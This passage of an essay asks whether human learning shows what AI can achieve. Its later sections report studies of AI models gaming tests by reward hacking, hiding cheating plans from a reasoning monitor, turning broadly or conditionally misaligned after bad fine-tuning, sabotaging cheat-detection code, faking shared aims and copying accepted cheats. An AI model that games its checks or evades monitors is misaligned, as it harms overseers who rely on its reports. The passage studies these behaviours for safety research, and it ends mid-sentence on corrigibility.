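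Some of these examples support the inference better than others. Sutskever counts language among the recent skills, although he puts more weight on the other two. Language is old enough for evolution to have had some effect, and children who turn makeshift speech into a full creole seem to add something of their own. Driving is more recent, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, often points out that a teenager learns it in about ten hours, but much of the skill may be inherited vision. Sutskever partly concedes this, recalling that at five he was excited about cars and could already recognise them well enough to drive.

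Ten hours is also optimistic. Britain's driving authority puts the average for people who pass their test at about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice. And a 17-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had

17 years × 365 days × 16 hours ≈ 99,000 hours

of experience with objects, speeds and other people's intentions. Driving lessons add less than a thousandth to that. The test compares what evolution supplied with how well people learn, and it leaves out what they have already learned.

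A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and his colleagues shows how much difference earlier knowledge makes. They had some people play a simple video game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, and gave others versions with the same underlying puzzle but objects that no longer looked or behaved like anything familiar. Players of the original finished in about two minutes, while those playing with most of the familiar cues removed took more than twenty. The game was new to everyone, so by Sutskever's test the original players' speed should have shown how well people learn, but most of it came from what they already knew about things like ladders and keys.

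Mathematics, too, may be less new to human minds than it looks. Infants and many animals can tell larger quantities from smaller ones, and Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene found in 2016 that professional mathematicians thinking about advanced statements use brain areas that also process number and space. Teachers have had centuries to find notation and exercises that suit human learners. Even so, most people need a decade of schooling to reach elementary calculus, and many never become reliable at it.

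Sutskever's test counts against the explanation that evolution gave people a special aptitude for algebra or programming. It doesn't show that people learn these skills quickly through a single learning principle. They may do it by combining many old abilities, which could be as hard to copy as an inherited aptitude for algebra. Testing this would require giving a learner the data without the inherited abilities. Researchers can't do that with a child, but they can do something close to it with a machine.

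### Words heard and words read

Alex Warstadt and his colleagues set up the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to see how much a language model can learn from about as much language as a child gets. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so by the age of 13 they have heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that gives

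11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

words read by the model for each word heard by the child. The developers of the strongest models no longer publish their figures.

Entrants in the challenge could train a model on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a stricter version. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The best entry of 2023 did so for about 85% of pairs. It did about as well as Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, and not much worse than individual people, who agree with the answer key about 89% of the time.

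A network with no built-in design for grammar can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from a child-sized amount of data. This weakens an old argument that children must be born with much of their knowledge of grammar. But the winning models went through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The models also remained far behind larger ones in general knowledge and reasoning, and could not have held a conversation with a seven-year-old.

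Attempts to imitate more of how children learn did not help much. Many entrants in 2023 gave their models simple sentences before complicated ones, as parents are thought to do with children, but few saw consistent gains. In the 2024 challenge, no entry in the track for learning from pictures and text together beat the organisers' baseline models. Entrants who used more computation for training tended to do better that year.

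Counting words may be the wrong comparison, however, because children also learn from what they see. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and so has received about 10^14 bytes, comparable with all the text used to train a very large model. On this measure the child has no great advantage in efficiency. But what a child sees is highly repetitive from one moment to the next, so it contains much less useful information than the number of bytes suggests. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, some of them after an initial delay, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words.

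Success in machines can also serve as an existence argument about people. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that most of today's AI systems learn by gradually correcting errors, and that their success counters the criticism that such learning is too weak to account for human abilities. He makes this conditional on AI being a useful model of human learning, and concedes that the machines get vastly more data than any person does. The BabyLM results remove most of that difference for grammar, but not for the rest of what a child knows.

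### Hours of play

Researchers can measure practice exactly in video games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) compared the practice time of a professional game tester with that of a DeepMind system that had learned to play 49 Atari games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. The system played each for about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break, and went over each moment about eight more times from memory.

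After all that training, the system was better than the tester at many of the games, but in Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, it got less than 10% of the tester's score. A later version eventually beat the tester at Frostbite, but after five hours it was hardly better than pressing buttons at random, and after 100 hours it had reached only 8% of the human score. Lake and his co-authors also pointed out that a person who knows the game can immediately play it for a different purpose, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the system would have had to be trained again.

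Four years later, the gap in practice time had gone, at least on average. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and his colleagues published in 2021, played each of 26 Atari games for two hours, like the human tester. Researchers compare scores with the formula

(agent − random) ÷ (human − random),

so that random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%. EfficientZero's average was above 190% and its median a little over 100%. It did this by learning to predict what would happen next in the game and planning ahead with those predictions, and it had no experience of anything outside the game it was playing.

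But the average hides large differences between games. In Frostbite, random play gets about 65 points and the tester got about 4,335. EfficientZero got about 296, so its gain over random play was 5% of the tester's ((296 − 65) ÷ (4,335 − 65)). It still had not learned something about ice floes and igloos that people seem to see within minutes. Lake and his co-authors were right that the machines of 2017 learned very differently from people, but by 2021 machines could learn most of the Atari games in two hours, so that difference had not shown a lasting limit on how quickly machines could learn them.

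### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to compare how well people and machines learn when neither has relevant knowledge. The puzzles assume only a few basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is a set of small games with no instructions, so players must also work out the goal. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all of these games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

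| Test | People | Best model by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% listed, about 53% like for like | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | someone solved every game | 100% |

The model scores come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The human figures don't all measure the same thing. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles of the first test. The 100% for the second test means that at least two people could solve each puzzle, because the designers had kept only such puzzles. This is a sound existence proof, but many readers took the figure for an ordinary person's score, when nobody had scored 100%. The designers' technical paper implies that the human score to compare with a model's is about 53%.

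Scores on the third test rose abruptly. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many actions the model and people needed, a direct measure of how much experience each took to learn a game. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's colleagues had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

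The median is a gentler standard than the one the foundation first chose, which was the second-best human player. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers dropped that standard partly because in at least one level a single unlucky choice at the start could spoil a player's score. The result also depends on what information is kept between moves. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry over only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its private reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 70.3% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the stricter condition with 81.2%.

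The higher figures seem the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI made a similar complaint in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning, although no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

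Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text before its first puzzle, and the human players had lived for decades before theirs. That suggests splitting Sutskever's complaint into two questions: how much experience a learner needs to become generally competent, and how much more it then needs for a new task. Models still need far more text to become competent than a person hears, but the best of them now need less practice than a typical person on small games with fixed rules.

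Some much smaller systems do fairly well on the puzzles without being trained on all that text. ARC Prize gave third place among its 2025 papers to Isaac Liao and his colleagues for a program that starts each puzzle with no earlier training and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44%. Neither system comes close to human performance, but they show that learning efficiently from a few examples depends partly on method, as Sutskever supposes, and that some of the methods already exist.

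People still have a very large cost advantage. Astra's best results cost $19,000 to $26,000 in testing, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Nearly all of that was for their time. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at ordinary electricity prices.

### A trial on ordinary office work

Unlike most jobs, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite endings. The research group Epoch AI has therefore been testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

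Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including the new GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Their high test scores carry over only partly to ordinary work, as one would expect of Sutskever's first student, who has practised a great deal on problems with known answers but has poor judgement elsewhere. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that tests overstate models' abilities because test-makers choose tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them.

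The trial isn't a clean measure of generalization, though, because Epoch's employees have had months or years to learn what their colleagues consider good work. A clever stranger given the same instructions might also fall short. To compare learning, Epoch would have to give a new employee and a model the same feedback for several weeks and see which improved more.

### Images that fool people too

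In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and others found that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify almost any photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known example of these adversarial images from the following year, a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Since people still saw a panda, many researchers took human vision as proof that a system can recognise objects without this weakness.

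Gamaleldin Elsayed and his co-authors tested the human half of that argument in 2018. They made images that fooled ten networks at once, adjusted them for the way the eye blurs whatever is off-centre, and flashed each on a screen for about 70 milliseconds. People chose between two answers, such as cat and dog, and gave the wrong one more often when the image had been altered to suggest it. The same alterations had much less effect when turned upside down, so people were not making mistakes just because the images were harder to see. Many people see one of the altered cats as a dog even when they have plenty of time to look.

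Small changes to a picture can influence people even when they have more than a brief flash to look at it. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and his colleagues showed people two nearly identical pictures, of a vase of flowers for example, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. People felt they were guessing, but they chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. Nobody mistook the flowers for a cat. In the same year Guy Gaziv and his colleagues used somewhat larger changes, calculated from networks already trained to resist such attacks, and often made people see a different object altogether.

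The comparison is also uneven because someone attacking a network can examine every connection and calculate which change to each pixel will do most damage. Nobody can do this with a brain, so all these experiments took images designed to fool machines and tested whether they also fooled people. Human vision has never faced an attack as well informed as those that routinely fool networks. It might withstand one, but we can't infer that from the fact that people still see a panda in an image altered to fool a network.

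People prove that a visual system can ignore tiny changes that ruin an ordinary network's performance, but not that it can resist every small change an expert attacker could devise. For natural difficulties, such as blurred or discoloured pictures, the human lead had largely gone by 2021, when Robert Geirhos and his colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of altered images. Those networks had trained on far more pictures than the 2012 winner.

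### Research mathematics without a child's efficiency

People may be better learners than machines, but machines can now do some of the hardest work in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of problems written to challenge professional mathematicians, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Both systems had learned from far more text than any mathematician could read.

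Human efficiency is therefore not necessary for research mathematics, just as flapping is not necessary for flight. A learner can make up for inefficiency with more data, and in mathematics developers can produce that data by setting a model millions of problems and having a computer check the answers. This practice costs little more than the electricity and chips. It makes Sutskever's comparison with the two students look weaker. AI models, which correspond to the student who only practised, have since solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century.

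Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorise, so finding one required using old techniques in a new situation, which is generalization by any ordinary definition. The claim that models generalize much worse than people now has to be narrower than it was in 2025. It still fits the results at Epoch, and it fitted GPT-5.6 Sol in July. That model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly at puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. A person who could prove the conjecture would be very unlikely to get stuck on the second level of such a game. OpenAI's explanation about lost reasoning accounts for much of that failure but not all, since its two settings only tripled a low score.

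The human example matters most where practice is scarce and nobody can check the answer automatically. A new employee learns from a few conversations what a particular manager considers a good report, and a doctor may see a rare disease twice in a career. Developers can't generate a million such cases without already knowing what a good outcome looks like. People manage with the few they get, so learning this way is possible, and there is a large reward for whoever gets a machine to do it. The successes in mathematics are not much evidence that anyone will do so soon, because they came from plentiful practice with automatically checked answers, which these situations don't offer.

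## Learning to care about what others value

Working out what others value takes only inference, but caring about it also takes motivation. People conflate the two when they argue that because children come to share their parents' values, a machine could do the same. A confidence trickster has to know what the victim hopes for, but does not care whether the victim gets it. Humans therefore prove that a mind can learn what others value and come to care about it, and also that it can learn this without caring.

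### Why watching people is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is one proposed way to teach a machine what people want, by having it observe their behaviour and infer the reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, even if it can predict what that person would do in every situation.

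They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns that reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do, and it contains all the person's skills, habits and mistakes. The machine sees only π and has to find a planner and a reward function that fit it:

*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose Ana walks to work on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones. Let *R* give +1 to the choice she makes in each kind of weather and −1 to the other. At least three accounts of her fit this behavior equally well.

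| Account of Ana | Her reward function | How she chooses | Dry days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R* | Takes the action with the highest reward | Walks | Bus |
| Anti-rational | −*R* | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Walks | Bus |
| Indifferent | Anything, even 0 for every action | Walks if it is dry and takes the bus if it is wet, whatever the reward | Walks | Bus |

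Watching Ana for longer would not help, because the three accounts make the same prediction for every day. The anti-rational account is available for anyone, since reversing both signs leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

If the first account is right, a good assistant should make sure Ana has her bus fare when it rains, but if the second is right, it should make her walk. A machine that can't rule out any reward function may do very badly, because whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

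Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The anti-rational account is about as simple as the rational one, because the two minus signs it adds barely lengthen the program. The indifferent account is among the simplest, because every account must contain enough information to produce Ana's behaviour and the indifferent account contains hardly anything else.

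A sensible account of a real person has to contain more, including where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to separate the effect of the digits from their liking for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is therefore longer than the silly ones. They support this with examples but don't prove it, though the point about minus signs does not depend on it.

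People infer each other's wants and often agree about them, so they must be using something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra beliefs about likely rewards and roughly rational behaviour normative assumptions. We assume, for example, that people usually dislike getting soaked, that they choose what they like more often than what they hate, and that someone who curses after missing a bus wanted to catch it. Ana's neighbour shares these assumptions and never considers the anti-rational account.

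Mild assumptions rule out the silliest accounts of what a person wants, but they don't settle hard cases, such as whether a smoker who keeps failing to give up wants cigarettes or wants to stop. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that hearing an argument can change people's minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational. The assumptions people share may therefore be enough for buying presents but too vague for a powerful machine that acts on its conclusions.

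The problem gets worse when the machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they like the products. It needs some assumption about which influences distort people's choices, and it can't get that assumption from the purchases.

Looking inside a person's brain could help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She will win unless Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she called because she worked out the odds from the cards. If she loves Bob and wants him to win, she called because she judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer could tell the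 motives apart by seeing whether her brain was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the observer knew which part of her brain represented what.

People infer what others want, and a machine with suitable assumptions could too, so none of this weakens the claim that such learning is possible. It does count against trying to learn what people want by observation alone.

### Whether understanding was ever the hard part

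Language models learn from human writing, which records more than what people did. It is full of remarks such as "she forgot her umbrella", in which the writer has already separated what someone wanted from what went wrong. A model must learn many of the assumptions behind such text to predict it well.

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most everyday moral questions, and people argued about what this implied, much of it concerning the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to get further from its centre, and the wish comes true without saving her. His colleague Nate Soares made a similar point in 2017 with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room. Critics said that GPT-4 would obviously not make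 such mistakes. MIRI's defenders answered that nobody had doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them.

Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), thought that both sides had missed a third problem:

- Understanding: the AI knows what people value, though it may keep this to itself or lie about it.
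- Specifying: people have something they can consult that says how good an outcome is.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to solving the second problem, at about the level of an ordinary person, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected AI to understand human values, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them, but concluded that MIRI should now think alignment is somewhat easier than it had thought before.

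Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well need good bearings, but a lack of them isn't what prevents people from building one.

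Other commenters disagreed about whether it is useful to have a model that can be asked what is good. One said that a very short program could phone a random person and ask the same question, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Another replied that the person would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making it. This is an advantage only if the rest of the system acts on the model's answer.

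Barnett seems right that specifying human values in words was easier than many people expected. A colleague of Yudkowsky's had admitted that neither of them foresaw AI becoming so good at language so early. But this is progress on inferring what people value, and one defender of MIRI's view explained why the motivation to act on it may not follow. False beliefs make a system worse at all kinds of tasks, so training tends to remove them, but a system that is indifferent to human welfare can predict a comet's orbit just as well as one that cares. A critic replied that developers can penalise bad conduct as easily as wrong answers. They can, but only when they notice the conduct, and a system may learn to behave well for more than one reason.

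### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

Scott Alexander raised this difficulty at the start of his 2022 conversation with Yudkowsky. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". The two lessons differ only for thefts that nobody will detect, and parents never punish those, so punishment alone can't show the child which lesson is right. Alexander said that most people end up with a real aversion to stealing, and asked why an AI would not.

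Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might be enough. A small child is bad at judging when it is safe to steal, so even the thefts that seem safe end in punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen biscuit is worth 1 to the child and a punishment costs 3, and that parents detect eight thefts in ten. Each theft then brings an average of

1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4,

which is worse than the 0 for never stealing. A careful adult whom others catch only one time in twenty would average 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85, so stealing would now pay. But someone who gave it up at five doesn't experiment again and never finds this out. The aversion lasts because the learner stopped testing it.

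Yudkowsky thought people bring much more innate structure to the lesson. He granted that Alexander's mechanism could teach a child an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, even though it is safe to press it together with a blue one. But he thought stealing was different, because our ancestors cheated one another and tried to detect cheats for so long that evolution gave people structure for dealing with it. Children use that structure when they respond to punishment, much as an animal with the right genes grows a thicker coat in the cold.

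Besides the Soviet failure to raise selfless citizens, Yudkowsky cited experimental psychology as a whole, giving the Wason selection task as an example. In this logic puzzle, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must say which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards show drinks and ages, most get it right, although the logic is the same. Yudkowsky said the usual explanation is a built-in ability to detect cheating. Some psychologists instead attribute the difference to the rule's wording and familiarity, so the puzzle is not strong evidence by itself. Even if Yudkowsky is right, people could be good at detecting cheating without being reluctant to cheat.

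A better candidate would make theft unpleasant even when nobody sees it. One example is Steven Byrnes's hypothesized "Approval Reward", a brain signal that makes real or imagined approval feel good. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the human aversion has an imperfect "unless I get caught" clause, which children display when they test what they can get away with.

Sociopaths, whom Alexander mentioned as people who learn only "don't get caught", are a counterexample to the idea that a human upbringing is enough to make a mind care about others. Many of them had parents and teachers who punished theft in the usual way, and they know what other people value, some of them very well. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old British twins, Essi Viding and her colleagues found that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, while the home that twins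 share accounted for almost none. This is evidence against upbringing as the main explanation, even though harsh childhoods are common among violent offenders.

Caring about what others value sometimes fails to develop even in a human brain, as in sociopaths. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the learner's structure matters, and it weakens any claim that such caring develops by default. A sociopath's brain is also like other people's in most respects, which gives slightly more reason to hope that the machinery behind caring is fairly simple.

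### What punishment taught a model

Researchers have treated a language model that cheats at programming much like the punished child. This cheating is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A model might write code that detects the test and prints the expected answer without solving the problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 result from Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI. They had a monitor model read another model's written reasoning, where that model often stated its plan to cheat. They then reduced the model's reward when the monitor found such a plan. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

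The model had in effect learned "don't get caught", and it didn't need cunning to learn this. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, and the model gains 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 for visible intent to cheat. Honest failure scores 0, open cheating scores 1 − 1 = 0, and concealed cheating scores 1. Training therefore strengthens concealed cheating, as long as the model sometimes happens to do it.

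Alexander's five-year-old settles on "never steal" because the child is clumsy and soon stops trying. Reinforcement learning makes a model try thousands of times, so it is likely to find a way to steal undetected if one exists. Alexander's mechanism might still work if all of the model's attempts at cheating failed, but developers would then need a monitor that the model can't fool at any point in training. That is a much stricter requirement than parents have to meet.

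### Bad code and bad advice

Most of the other experiments reward misconduct and look at how widely the models then misbehave. The best-known line of this work began in 2025, when Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned language models (gave them extra training) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The models then gave harmful answers about matters unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effects were strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model called Qwen2.5-Coder.

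The rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across a set of 48 fixed in advance. Training on secure code had no such effect, and in the original tests neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. So the models were learning from more than the code itself, since the flaws were a betrayal only when they were slipped into someone's program without telling them.

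Nadaf gives two explanations for why training on code would affect a model's medical advice. The first is that training changes the model's representation of what sort of character is writing, which it uses in every context. The second is that the broad effect is a by-product, because some of the internal changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

To test them, Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen model process the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and used the differences in its internal activity to define a small set of directions. Removing those directions throughout later training on bad advice reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to 0. Adding them to a model without that training produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. This favours the first explanation, but it comes from a single model,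 and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf's models also didn't reproduce the effect of the classroom framing, giving harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject talk of an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They could largely predict which questions would draw harmful answers by measuring how closely the model's internal representation of a question resembled its representation of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the correction depended on the length of the answers. The spread of misalignment has appeared in many experiments, so it is probably real, but its size and cause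 are much less certain.

A model can also learn to behave well in some contexts and badly in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish recipe containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for a reply formatted like code.

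Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem. Models trained on the classroom version of the insecure code, which had looked harmless in 2025, also misbehaved when the question mentioned an educational purpose. These models had learned to behave badly in settings that resembled the bad examples, not in settings where they were less likely to be caught. A developer who tests only in other settings would see a model that seems to have learned "don't steal".

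### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to cheat in training would also misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

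Then they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model cheated just as readily, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it in training its own products. A child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually become a liar, because bluffing is part of the game, and the new instructions seem to have had a similar effect.

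Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They gave the model 103 programming problems with wrong tests and told it about ways to cheat. In one of their measures of misalignment, the model was a trading assistant at a firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human portfolio manager was caught breaking securities rules, and it had a chance to frame someone. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a combined score, while those that never learned to cheat did not. When the instructions permitted cheating, the models that cheated scored about the same as those that never did. The effect is not universal, since another team they cite found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models it tested.

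They mainly wanted to know whether a model could receive the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that cheating helps developers find weaknesses and is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to defend this view in conversation, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

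The documents changed what the model said about cheating without changing what it learned from cheating, so asking a model about its opinions may be a poor way to check its moral education. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it, as intended. Their method worked when they taught the model a new association between cheating and certain ethical opinions.

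### One accepted cheat

Vaid studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which were given no further training. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

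Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and repeated the test with other models.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
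| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the difference between the companies may not be stable.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Where an AI reviewer judged the work, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated. Permission can't explain those cases, and Vaid's other explanation is that agents learned from the record a method that works. Warnings from an honest teammate helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when nobody had accepted the cheat, compared with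 82% when it was recorded as accepted.

Vaid compares the agents to people, who also break rules more often when they see others do so with approval. The agents do resemble people in this way, but their lapses were mostly short-lived. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models never changed, so whatever the agents picked up was in the text they were reading.

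### Which account of the child the models fit

Yudkowsky's doubt that a machine would respond to punishment as a child does fits Baker's result well, but it fits the other experiments less well. None of these models has evolved instincts for living among cheats, yet several drew different lessons from the same act depending on whether it was a betrayal or was permitted. They must have acquired that distinction in training, probably from human writing. A learner can therefore come to read a moral meaning into what it does without inheriting the structure for it.

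Alexander had asked whether designers could find out what makes a learner take a rule to heart. The encouraging result for Alexander is that a sentence in the instructions could change which lesson the model learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that models learn the broad lesson because the training process finds it more easily than the narrow one. If that is also true of good conduct, training on a modest amount of honest work might make a model honest in general. But these experiments mostly taught bad behaviour, and further good training did not remove it completely, which suggests that good behaviour may not generalise in the same way.

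Refusing to cheat can't show that a model cares about the rule, even when it refuses 84 times out of 84. A model that had learned only to avoid detection would also report the faulty test if it suspected an experiment, just as Alice would make the same call for love or for money. To tell these motives apart, researchers need cases in which the model has good reason to believe nobody will check, or a way to read them from its internal activity.

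## Accepting correction and using power with restraint

While nobody can reliably tell which lesson a model has learned, its developers need to be able to stop it and retrain it when they discover that it learned the wrong one. This is easy as long as the model either can't prevent them or doesn't try to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a system that would be able to resist but have no reason to. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must:

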